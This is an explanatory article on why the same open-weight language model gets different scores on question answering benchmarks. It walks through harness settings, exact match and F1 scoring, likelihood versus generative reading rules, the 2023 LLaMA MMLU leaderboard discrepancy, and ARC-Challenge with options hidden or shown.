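# Why the same open-weight model gets different scores on reading comprehension and question answering benchmarks

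## How a benchmark score is produced

A question answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions and reference answers that lets researchers give different systems the same test. In a reading comprehension benchmark, each question also comes with a passage, and the system has to find or work out the answer from it. Open-weight language models, which include the Llama, Falcon, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, are models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their makers report scores on these benchmarks when they release a model.

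Anyone can rerun a benchmark on an open-weight model because its parameters are public, and people who do so often get a different score with the same model and questions. The difference comes from the protocol, which includes the wording around each question, the worked examples before it, the software that runs the model, the rule for marking the output right or wrong, and many smaller choices. A score describes the model and the protocol together, though readers tend to treat it as a property of the model alone.

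### From dataset to number

An evaluation harness is software that feeds benchmark questions to a model, collects the output and computes a score. One widely used example, the LM Evaluation Harness, comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes its work as a chain that runs from the dataset through prompts, model responses and filters to a final number. An invented passage shows what happens along the way:

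> The Orrin footbridge opened in 1932 with a wooden deck. The spring flood of 1951 carried the deck away, and the town rebuilt it in steel two years later.

The question is "What destroyed the wooden deck?" and the reference answer is "the spring flood of 1951".

Datasets usually come in splits: a training set, a validation set (also called the development set) and a test set. Benchmark makers often keep the test answers private to prevent cheating, so many published scores come from the validation set. Suppose the footbridge question belongs there. The harness inserts it into a prompt template, a fixed arrangement of labels and separators:

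```
Passage: The Orrin footbridge opened in 1932 with a wooden deck. [...]
Question: What destroyed the wooden deck?
Answer:
```

A prompt can use other labels, such as "Context:" instead of "Passage:", and can begin with a line of instructions. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* lists more than thirty settings for a task, including the string that separates the prompt from the answer, which is a single space by default.

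A protocol may also put example questions with their answers before the question being tested. Each example is called a shot, so a 5-shot score comes from prompts with five examples. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the LM Evaluation Harness, explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the harness takes these examples from a dedicated split if the task names one, otherwise from the training set, then from the validation set, and in the worst case from other questions in the test set.

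Some benchmarks can be run either open-book, with the passage, or closed-book, where the model must answer from its parameters alone. No model could answer the footbridge question closed-book, because the bridge does not exist. For questions about real events, both versions are in use and go by the benchmark's name.

The harness then gives the model the prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model returns the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The harness picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. It repeats this until the model produces a stop sequence, which is a string the harness treats as the end of the answer, or the text reaches a length limit. For example, the model might write "A flood in 1951." and then, after a blank line, start a new question of its own. If the stop sequence is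 a blank line, the harness keeps only "A flood in 1951."

The harness then parses the answer from the remaining text. Little parsing is needed here, but when a model reasons through the passage first, its answer is surrounded by other text, and the harness needs a rule to extract it, often a regular expression (a search pattern for text). The evaluation in *BOS Summary* (2026), for instance, keeps the text after "Answer:" and deletes any text that runs on into the next turn of a dialogue. EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* gives a configuration that applies a strict rule and a lenient rule to the same output, so one run of one model yields two scores.

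The harness then normalises the model's answer, usually by converting it to lower case, removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces. This turns "A flood in 1951." into "flood in 1951". The harness uses a metric to score the result against the reference answer, then averages the scores over all questions.

The score also depends on how the results are averaged. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions. Its official script averages over all questions. Averaging the 57 subject scores instead can change the result by several percentage points, according to Biderman and colleagues, and researchers often do not report which method they used.

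### Exact match and token F1

Two metrics cover most free-text answers. Both go back to Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a stretch of the paragraph. Exact match gives 1 if the normalised answer equals the normalised reference and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{EM}(a,r)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{norm}(a)=\mathrm{norm}(r)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

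Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the answer has |a| words after normalisation, the reference has |r|, and they share m, then precision P, recall R and their harmonic mean F1 are

$$P=\frac{m}{|a|},\qquad R=\frac{m}{|r|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2m}{|a|+|r|}$$

with F1 set to 0 when nothing overlaps. If a question has several references, the harness takes the best score over all of them.

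For the footbridge, the answer "flood in 1951" has three words and the reference "spring flood of 1951" has four. They share "flood" and "1951", so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 4/7, or 0.57. Exact match is 0, although a human marker would accept the answer. If a second annotator had written "a flood", the F1 against that reference would be 0.50, and the higher score, 0.57, would count.

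Small failures in earlier steps can change the F1 score. Suppose the harness had no stop sequence and the answer ran on into "Question: Who built the bridge?" Normalisation would leave four of the extra words, making the answer seven words long and lowering F1 to 4/11, or 0.36, even though the model understood the passage equally well. F1 can also be too high, as with the answer "not the spring flood of 1951", which scores 8/9, or 0.89, but means the opposite of the reference.

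The underlying difficulty, which Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem, is that people can express one idea in many different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being tested. Word overlap is easier to compute and serves as a substitute. Two exact match scores may still rest on different normalisation, because the exact match metric in the LM Evaluation Harness has optional settings for ignoring case, punctuation or chosen patterns.

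### Likelihood scoring and generative scoring

The procedure so far is generative scoring: the model writes an answer, and the harness extracts it and compares it with the reference. Another way round the Key Problem is to fix the possible answers in advance. In likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The harness takes each candidate answer, computes how probable the model finds it as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable candidate as the model's choice. For a prompt x and a candidate y made of tokens y₀, y₁ and so on, it adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

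$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid x,\,y_0,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

One pass through the model is enough for each candidate, because the model returns a prediction at every position of the text at once.

The footbridge question could be made multiple-choice, with the options A (a fire), B (a flood), C (a collision) and D (an earthquake). A model might then give the next token a probability of 0.35 for "The", 0.30 for "B", 0.20 for "A", 0.08 for "C" and 0.02 for "D". Likelihood scoring compares only the four letters, and "B" has the highest probability among them, so the answer is marked correct. Under generative scoring, the model writes "The flood of 1951 carried it away". A parser that accepts only a single letter finds no answer in that sentence, so the model gets no point. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives a similar example, a biology question on which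 the most likely next word was "Zygote", which was not among the options.

Unlike scoring based on generated answers, likelihood scoring never penalises a model for answering in the wrong form, but it still requires a choice of what to show the model and what to score. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the lettered options and the harness scores the letters. In the cloze formulation, the prompt omits the options and the harness scores the text of each one. Cloze scoring puts long options at a disadvantage because every extra token lowers the summed log-probability, so harnesses offer corrections for length.

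### What the benchmarks ask

Ten benchmarks account for most of the disputed scores.

| Benchmark | Task | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Find the answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, or abstain if it is not there | Exact match, token F1 |
| QuAC | Answer the next question in a dialogue about a Wikipedia section, using words from the section | Token F1 |
| CoQA | Answer the next question in a conversation about a passage, in free text | Token F1 |
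| DROP | Count, add, subtract, compare or sort facts from a passage | Exact match, and an F1 that is strict about numbers |
| BoolQ | Answer a real search query with yes or no, given a Wikipedia passage | Accuracy |
| HotpotQA | Combine facts from two Wikipedia articles | Exact match, token F1 |
| Natural Questions | Answer a real Google query, with a Wikipedia page or closed-book | Exact match, for the short-answer version |
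| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question, with documents or closed-book | Exact match against a list of accepted names, token F1 |
| MMLU | Choose among four options in exam questions from 57 subjects | Accuracy |
| ARC | Choose the answer to a school science question, from an Easy or a Challenge set | Accuracy |

The footbridge passage could serve several of these benchmarks. "In what year did the town rebuild the deck?" would suit DROP, because the reader has to add two to 1951. "Was the deck always steel?" would suit BoolQ. "What destroyed the steel deck?" would suit SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions for which the passage contains a plausible but wrong answer.

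*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that look answerable, written by crowdworkers, to the original SQuAD. In the development set, 5,945 of the 11,873 questions have no answer in the paragraph. On those, abstaining scores 1 and anything else scores 0, under both exact match and F1. A system that never answers therefore gets 50 percent on the development set, and a score of 55 is only 5 points better than that. The systems of 2018 estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when it exceeded a threshold tuned on the development set. A language model that writes text has no such output, so each evaluator has to decide what counts as abstaining (perhaps "unanswerable" or an empty string) and whether to tell the model about it in the prompt.

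QuAC (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) consists of dialogues in which a "student" asks about a section of Wikipedia that only the "teacher" can see. About a fifth of its questions have no answer. Answers average about 15 tokens, against 3 in SQuAD, so exact matches are rare and F1 is the main metric. Choi and colleagues also excluded questions on which human annotators agreed poorly from their scoring, roughly a tenth of the annotations. Later evaluators have set up the task differently. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) picks a question from the dialogue at random and supplies at least two earlier question-answer pairs, so the opening questions of a dialogue never come up.

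CoQA looks similar but differs in ways that affect scoring. Its answers are free text, averaging 2.7 words. Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) found that a third of them do not appear word for word in the passage, mostly because they are a plain "yes" or "no". Only 1.3 percent of the questions have no answer, and the reference answer for those is "unknown".

For the multiple-choice sets, accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Random guessing among four options gives 25 percent on average. On BoolQ, always answering yes gives about 62 percent.

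### Base models and instruct models

Most open-weight families include a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruct model, which is the base model after further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Given the footbridge prompt with no examples, a base model may well produce the answer, but it may just as plausibly produce more questions, as on a school worksheet. Examples help because they give the model a pattern to continue. Likelihood scoring helps more because the model doesn't have to write anything, and Biderman and colleagues recommend it for base models and for small or weak models.

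Generative scoring is closer to how people use instruct models, which is by reading what they write. These models are designed to take prompts in a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. Some now reason at length before they answer, but likelihood scoring compares the candidate answers immediately after the prompt, which leaves no room for that reasoning. According to the release notes for version 0.4.12 of the harness (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*), the software now blocks using a reasoning mode with likelihood tasks. Earlier versions allowed it and failed silently.

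If a report lists a base model's likelihood score next to an instruct model's generative score, it is comparing two protocols as well as two models. Open-weight models can be scored by either method. Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, so their models can be scored only by the generative method.

### The harnesses and their versions

Four harnesses come up repeatedly in disputes about scores. The LM Evaluation Harness covers more than 60 standard benchmarks, with hundreds of variants, and formerly computed the scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models run by the company Hugging Face. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) comes from Stanford University. Lighteval is Hugging Face's own harness, and OpenCompass is an open-source framework from China. All four can run the MMLU benchmark, but their MMLU scores are not necessarily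 interchangeable. In *Beyond Metrics*, Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024) scored three Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions, using the methods of OpenCompass and the LM Evaluation Harness. They traced most of the disparities between frameworks to how each one selects the model's answer.

A single harness can also support several protocols. EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* for version 0.5 describes built-in formats for multiple-choice, cloze, free generation and step-by-step reasoning, and a user can switch a task between them by adding a short suffix on the command line.

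Harnesses also change over time. The May 2026 release notes from Sutawika and colleagues list a fix to the template for RACE, a reading comprehension benchmark, which had kept a blank marker and dropped the body of the question. Another fix was to GPQA, a science benchmark, where a clean-up rule had corrupted answers that contained brackets. A model tested on either task before and after its fix therefore received different text under the same task name.

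Version numbers guard against this. Each task in the LM Evaluation Harness has one, and EleutherAI tells contributors to raise it whenever a change breaks the task's earlier behaviour. Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations from the UK government, uses a two-part version, set out in its *Task Versioning* rules. The number rises when new results may not be comparable with old ones, and the letter rises when the way of calling the task changes. A move from 1-C to 2-C therefore means that scores from the two versions may not be comparable. Readers can use these versions only if reports state them.

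### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Disputes over scores often mix up three separate matters.

To get the same score each time it runs the same command, a team needs to hold the weights, the harness version, the task version and the decoding settings fixed. Even then, the program that runs the model can affect the score. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026) warns that vLLM, a fast inference program, occasionally produces different output from Hugging Face's standard library.

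Another question is whether an outside team can reproduce the score in a published report. A repeatable command does not guarantee this. When the Open LLM Leaderboard showed much lower MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA models than Meta's paper did, Hugging Face found that the two sides had run different code. It published the exact code versions behind its own comparison, so anyone can rerun them and get the same disagreement. Outside teams often cannot even try to reproduce scores for closed models. Biderman and colleagues point out that Meta had to copy the scores of Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla from those models' papers, because neither model was available to run.

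The last is whether the ranking of models stays the same when the protocol changes. If a new template lowers every model's score by five points, the drop looks alarming but doesn't affect the choice between models. If it lowers one family's scores by ten points and leaves another's unchanged, the order can flip, which is called a rank reversal. Hugging Face saw the order of models change between three implementations of MMLU. For someone choosing between models, a stable ranking matters more than the other two, but a team can satisfy both of those without testing for it.

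### How much of a gap is chance

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, and a different set of questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

BoolQ has 3,270 validation questions. At 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 3,270, or about 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the score is 80 percent, give or take 1.4 points. Scores on smaller benchmarks are less precise. In experiments by Biderman and colleagues, the 95 percent intervals extend 0.7 to 0.8 points either side of the score on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and 2.2 to 2.9 points on ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172.

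If two scores come from separate sets of questions, their errors combine, so the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.4 times that of either score. For two sets the size of BoolQ, that is 1.0 point, so a difference of less than 2 points could easily be due to chance.

Most protocol comparisons, however, test the same model on the same questions twice. The formula then overstates the uncertainty, because only questions whose marks change affect the difference in scores. Suppose a new template turns 60 correct BoolQ answers wrong and 20 wrong ones correct. The score falls by 40 questions out of 3,270, or 1.2 points. The standard error of that change is roughly √80 / 3,270, or 0.27 points, where 80 is the number of changed questions. The drop is more than four times its standard error, although it would fit inside the ordinary interval around a single score.

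The formula applies to accuracy and exact match, where each question scores 0 or 1. For token F1 it gives an upper limit, because scores vary less with partial credit. The formula also assumes that questions are independent, which is rarely true in reading comprehension. The 11,873 development questions of SQuAD 2.0 come from only 35 articles, about 340 per article, so a model that does poorly on one article can lose points on many questions at once. This makes the true uncertainty larger than the formula's estimate.

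## MMLU scored by three codebases

Hugging Face started the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023 because one of its research teams had tried to reproduce published results and found it nearly impossible. Those results came without code, and most relied on prompts or settings chosen to raise the model's score, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The leaderboard would instead test every open-weight model with the same software, EleutherAI's harness.

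Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023 with a paper that reported a score of about 63 percent on MMLU for the largest, LLaMA-65B. The model scored 48.8 percent in the leaderboard's harness, behind Falcon-40B, a smaller model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Users began to doubt the leaderboard's scores, and one of them reran LLaMA in HELM and got a result close to the paper's.

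Meta's team had adapted the code of the Berkeley researchers who created MMLU, rather than using EleutherAI's harness. In June 2023 Hugging Face therefore ran eight models through the original Berkeley code, HELM, and the January 2023 version of the harness. All three codebases used the same questions and put five worked examples in the prompt.

### The wording of the prompts

An invented biology question shows how the three prompts differed.

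| Part of the prompt | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic line | The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology. | The same, with an extra space | None |
| Question | Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar? | Question: Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar? | Question: Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar? |
| Label above the options | None | None | Choices: |
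| Options | A. oxygen, B. carbon dioxide, C. nitrogen, D. helium (one per line) | The same | The same |
| Last line | Answer: | Answer: | Answer: |

Meta did not publish its prompt at first. The person who wrote the MMLU code for the LLaMA paper later posted an example in the discussion *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*. The prompt starts directly with the question, has no label except "Answer:", and has a blank line between worked examples.

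The same person warned that some prompts become very long once five examples are placed before the question. Meta's code cut the excess from the left, so the score depended on how much text the model could accept. Another user pointed out that cutting from the right would be much worse, because it would remove the question. Hugging Face mentioned that the order of the five examples might also differ, but did not investigate it.

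### Three ways of reading the answer

The codebases differed more in what they did after "Answer:".

The original code uses likelihood scoring on the letters A, B, C and D. HELM uses generative scoring and marks the question wrong unless the model's most probable token is the correct letter.

The January 2023 version of the harness compared whole answers. According to Hugging Face, each candidate was the letter followed by the option's text, as in "B. carbon dioxide", and the harness summed the log-probabilities of all its tokens. In the discussion of the LLaMA scores, a harness developer said instead that the target was the text alone, "carbon dioxide", which the developer considered closer to normal practice in language research. On either account, the option's wording affected the score.

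Suppose a model sees the biology question without any worked examples and gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| CO2 | 0.30 |
| oxygen | 0.25 |
| carbon | 0.22 |
| B | 0.12 |
| A | 0.06 |
| C | 0.03 |
| D | 0.02 |

As with the footbridge question, the first two rules disagree: the original code gives the point because B leads the other letters, and HELM gives nothing because the model writes "CO2". If the harness scores the text alone, it needs the probability of both words in "carbon dioxide". With a probability of 0.9 for "dioxide" after "carbon", the sum is

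$$\ln 0.22+\ln 0.9\approx-1.62$$

The log-probability of "oxygen" is ln 0.25, or −1.39, which is higher than the right answer's, so the harness picks oxygen and marks the model wrong. The model put about half of its probability on the right gas, but split it between two names, and the harness counted only one. If the letter came first, as in Hugging Face's description, the model would probably be marked right, since B is twice as likely as A and the model can easily copy the option after its letter.

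Worked examples reduce the problem, which is a large part of why MMLU scores are usually 5-shot.

### The scores and the reversal

Hugging Face's results, in percent, are as follows. The last column is the harness score minus the original one.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 | −12.7 |
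| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 | −0.9 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 | +9.6 |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original code and by 6.6 under HELM, but trails it by 3.9 under the harness. Falcon-40B, unchanged, moves from third place to first under the harness. The 95 percent confidence interval on MMLU is less than a point either side, so none of these gaps is plausibly due to chance.

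A second reversal occurs lower in the ranking, where LLaMA-7B goes from 9.7 points ahead of Falcon-7B under the original code to 0.8 behind under the harness. Noise could explain the 0.8-point gap, but not the loss of the 9.7-point lead. The harness also narrows the gap between the best and worst models from 38 points to 19.

Scoring every model with the same protocol makes the comparison consistent, but these figures show that the ranking still depends on which protocol is used. Before they came out, one user had argued that the absolute numbers hardly mattered, because every model on the leaderboard got the same prompt and the better model would still come out ahead. The harness developer agreed that the choice of protocol shouldn't matter, and added that if it did, "that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

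HELM and the original code give similar scores, even though HELM's rule looks much stricter. No model's two scores differ by more than 2.4 points, which suggests that after five examples most models do answer with a letter. The rule can't explain all of the remaining differences, because five of the eight models score higher under HELM. If the correct letter is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, it is also the most probable of the four letters, so on identical prompts HELM's rule can never give a higher score than the original one. The wording of the prompt, or some other difference between the two codebases, must account for the higher HELM scores.

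Two codebases can give the same model different scores even when both have it generate its answer. Users in the discussion *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* cited a fourth implementation, by a researcher named Yao, which gave LLaMA-65B about 63 and Falcon-40B 49. HELM gave Falcon-40B 57.1. A reply from the leaderboard's side called Yao's code incorrect with respect to the original because it generated answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the choices, although HELM also generated answers.

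### Why weak models gained

The three weakest models score 25 to 27 percent under the original code and 33 to 35 percent under the harness. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the original code's scores alone would suggest that these models know almost nothing about the subjects in MMLU.

To answer with a letter, a model has to recognise the right option and connect it to its label in the list. A model that can't connect options to labels may put most of its probability on "A" for every question, whatever it knows about the subject. Comparing the probabilities of the option texts removes the need for labels. A model that has often read about plants and carbon dioxide may give "carbon dioxide" a higher probability than "helium", even when it gives B no higher probability than D.

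Biderman and colleagues read through the output of GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's own model, and concluded that it performed at chance when scored on answer letters because it did not follow the task and its output format, and that it did better with other prompts. They add that if letter scoring had been the convention when the model appeared, its developers might have decided that their training data was garbage and spent a lot of time and computing power on the wrong problem.

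This explanation works better if the harness compared the text alone, as its developer said. If the letter were included, much of a model's difficulty choosing between letters would carry over into the total. Some of the gain may also come from something other than knowledge, because whole-text scoring favours short or natural-sounding options, which can help a model when the right answers happen to have those features. Hugging Face's table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from knowledge and how much from this bias.

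The effect is reversed for strong models, which can already use the labels. They gain little from the text and lose points when the correct option is long or oddly phrased. Biderman and colleagues later found a similar split on MMLU, this time without worked examples, when they compared letter scoring with a prompt style they call "hybrid". Falcon-7B scored 29.1 with the hybrid style and 25.4 with letters, while Mistral-7B scored 48.3 with the hybrid style and 58.6 with letters. In the next case, ARC-Challenge, the prompt omits the options altogether.

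### The fault that hit LLaMA

Model strength doesn't fully explain how much the scores in the table change between codebases. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B are less than three points apart under the original code, but under the harness LLaMA-30B scores 12.7 points lower and Falcon-40B 3.1 points lower.

Users blamed a fault in tokenisation, the step that cuts text into tokens. To score a candidate answer, the harness must separate the answer's tokens from the prompt's. The simple method is to tokenise the two separately and join the results, but Biderman and colleagues warn that this doesn't always give the same tokens as the full text would. Suppose a tokeniser turns " B" into one token when it follows "Answer:", but into a space and a "B" when the string is tokenised by itself. The model then has to rate a sequence that was rare in its training data, and the probability comes out wrong. Model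 families use different tokenisers, so this fault can lower one family's scores without affecting another's. The harness now avoids most such cases by moving any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer.

In the discussion of the LLaMA results, one user reported that a later version of the harness raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about 5 points on average and brought LLaMA-65B to 63.7. The user credited the tokenisation fix, but said they didn't know exactly how it worked or why only LLaMA models were affected. EleutherAI merged two repairs at around that time, and a volunteer also rewrote the MMLU task to match the original code. The reported figures don't show how much each change contributed. The answer format can evidently lower a strong model's score by 10 points, as it did for Mistral-7B under the hybrid style, so tokenisation may not account for the whole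 gain.

### Repairing the scores

Hugging Face considered choosing the implementation with the highest average score, reasoning that it would best show the models' abilities. It thought this would be the original code, although its own table gives HELM a slightly higher average, 42.6 against 42.3. It also worried that limiting models to four letters might help weak ones too much. It stayed with the community's harness, adopted the version that now followed the original code, and reran all the models. Meanwhile, the leaderboard's developers stopped displaying models that had only an old MMLU score, so that old and new scores would not appear together. A note in Hugging Face's code history records this change.

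The repair restored LLaMA-65B to roughly its published score, but LLaMA-7B's scores still differed. The volunteer's rewrite gave LLaMA-7B 32.2, against 35.1 in Meta's paper, while LLaMA-13B matched its published 46.9 exactly. Later, a user ran the version of the harness named on the leaderboard and got 35.6 for LLaMA-7B, where the leaderboard had shown 38.3. Hugging Face's staff replied in *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository* that they were investigating a small discrepancy for LLaMA models.

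### What became of the leaderboard

Hugging Face then kept the harness version fixed so that all entries stayed comparable. But EleutherAI continued to change the software, and people with newer versions again got scores that differed from the leaderboard's. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers had meanwhile begun to train models for the leaderboard's exact format, down to the separators in the prompts.

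In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the leaderboard with a second version, which ran on an updated harness. The new version replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options per question, because MMLU's questions had become too easy, some had wrong answers, and newer models showed signs of having trained on benchmark data. It also rescaled scores so that random guessing counted as zero. This would have changed GPT-NeoX-20B's old MMLU scores from 26.2 and 33.3 to 1.6 and 11.1, widening the gap between codebases from 7.1 to 9.5 points.

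The second version lasted less than a year. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" in a post on Hugging Face's site and recommended several others. They covered vision models, reward models, agents and human preferences between chatbots, so none was a direct replacement. One commenter complained that independent developers had lost the only place to compare their models with everyone else's. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models.

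In February 2026 Hugging Face launched a successor in which each benchmark's page has its own leaderboard and anyone can submit a score for any model. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) gives disagreement between published scores as one reason for the new system, along with top models now exceeding 91 percent on MMLU. Each benchmark comes with a file that defines how to run it. A score gets a "verified" badge if it was run on Hugging Face's own service with Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK government. But according to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* documentation, a submission needs only the dataset, the task and the score. Notes on the set-up are optional, so people can still publish an unverified score with as little explanation as LLaMA's had.

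The different reading rules are also still in use. HELM requires the model to generate a letter, both in the MMLU leaderboard that Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced and in the version that *Position* (2026) analysed. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of small models from Liquid AI, combines two rules. Its software takes the most probable token and, if that isn't a valid letter, takes the most probable of the four letters instead. This almost always gives the same mark as comparing the four letters from the start. The marks can differ only when the tokenizer has separate tokens for "B" with and without a space. The software also presents each worked example as a turn in a conversation, which none of the three 2023 codebases did.

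IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared record format for their results and uses LLaMA-65B as its opening example. The proposed database would keep both of the model's scores, 63.7 and 48.8, as valid and list the harness that produced each, without marking either as the correct one. It would also accept a score submitted without a harness name, but would issue a warning.

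## ARC-Challenge with and without the options shown

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, it reported that the 8B instruct model scored 83.4 percent on ARC-Challenge, the harder of the two ARC sets, with no worked examples. People who downloaded the weights got much lower scores. In *Can someone reproduce the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models?*, the user damoict reported usually getting around 60 percent, even with the big models, for which Meta reported about 95. Another user ran the older Llama 3 8B Instruct in EleutherAI's harness and got about 56 percent, compared with Meta's 82.4.

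The two sides used different prompts. According to Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*, Meta asked its instruct models to write the letter of the right option. For its base models, Meta put 25 worked examples and all the options in the prompt and compared the probabilities of the letters. The harness's standard ARC-Challenge task doesn't show the options or their letters. In CloverLM's *arc_challenge.yaml*, a lightly modified copy of the task's configuration file, the prompt contains only the question and "Answer:", and the harness scores the text of each option as a continuation.

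Neural Magic, a company that compresses models, changed the harness to follow Meta's prompts. Its *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-quantized.w8a8* (2024) lists a score of 81.4 for the uncompressed 8B instruct model, a gap of 2 points, or about 23 questions, from Meta's score. EleutherAI's harness now has a similar task. Its notes, *LLAMA Evals*, say that Meta also dropped eight questions with fewer than four options, too few to move a score by a full point.

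Scores can still differ when the options are shown. In January 2025, jubueche reported in *Challenges in Reproducing Zero-Shot Accuracy for ARC-C* that Llama 3.2 1B Instruct scored 39 percent when shown the options and asked for a single letter, compared with Meta's 59.4 percent. Adding ten worked examples raised the score to 51.3 percent. This is one user's report about one small model, but some other part of the protocol evidently mattered too.

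### One question in two formulations

Neural Magic's rerun changed the prompt, the chat template and the scoring rule together, so it can't isolate the effect of showing the options. Base models allow a cleaner comparison because likelihood scoring works with or without the options in the prompt.

The table shows an ARC-Challenge question about George, who rubs his hands together to warm them, in both formulations. The layout comes from *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models.

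| Part of the prompt | Multiple-choice formulation | Cloze formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Question: George wants to warm his hands [...] Which skin surface will produce the most heat? | The same |
| First option | A. dry palms | Not shown |
| Second option | B. wet palms | Not shown |
| Third option | C. palms covered with oil | Not shown |
| Fourth option | D. palms covered with lotion | Not shown |
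| Last line | Answer: | Answer: |
| What the harness scores | The letters A, B, C and D | The text of each option, one at a time |

In the cloze formulation, the prompt doesn't list "wet palms" as an alternative when the model scores "dry palms". But the question asks which surface produces the *most* heat, so the answer depends on the other options. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example of a question about which item has the greatest mass, with "puppy" as one option. "Puppy" is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse.

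Borchmann estimated that 31 percent of ARC-Challenge questions and 21 percent of ARC-Easy questions are hard to answer without seeing the other options. The estimate comes from GPT-4o, which sorted the questions using examples that set a fairly loose standard for "hard". One example labels a question about the best tool for seeing the cells of a leaf as unanswerable, although most people would say "a microscope" without seeing the options. The true shares may therefore be lower. Gu and colleagues point out that cloze scoring also can't deal properly with an option such as "none of the above".

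Borchmann then ran the same base models with the options shown and hidden in the harness, whose standard configuration hides them. Much of ARC-Challenge's apparent difficulty came from hiding the options. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64 percent with them hidden and 93 percent with them shown. ARC-Easy scores rose much less, so the gap between the two sets shrank by as much as a factor of six.

### Which formulation the developers used

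Developers rarely state which formulation they used for a published score. Borchmann worked it out by running twelve base models both ways and checking which result was closer to the developer's figure. Results for nine of the models are below. The runs used no worked examples, except those for Mixtral 8x22B, which used 25.

| Model | Published score | Options hidden | Options shown |
|---|---|---|---|
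| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 57.4 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9 | 64.2 | 91.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5 | 54.1 | 74.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7 | 59.9 | 83.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.7 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 59.0 | 60.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.4 | 47.3 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 53.2 | 53.2 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 65.8 | 90.0 |

Most of the matches are close enough to leave little doubt. Gemma 2 27B is less clear. Its published score is 5.6 points above the nearer result, so Google's protocol probably differed in some other way as well. Borchmann's table labels DeepSeek 67B as having the options shown, but this looks like a mistake, because the published 59.0 fits the result with the options hidden.

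Meta evidently switched formulation between Llama 2 and Llama 3, as did Mistral between its two Mixtral models. Meta's published scores rise by 35.5 points from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B. When both models are tested with the same formulation, the improvement is 6.8 points with the options hidden or 11.7 with them shown.

Showing the options also reverses some rankings. Qwen 14B scores 6.8 points below Mistral 7B when the options are hidden and 12.0 points above it when they are shown.

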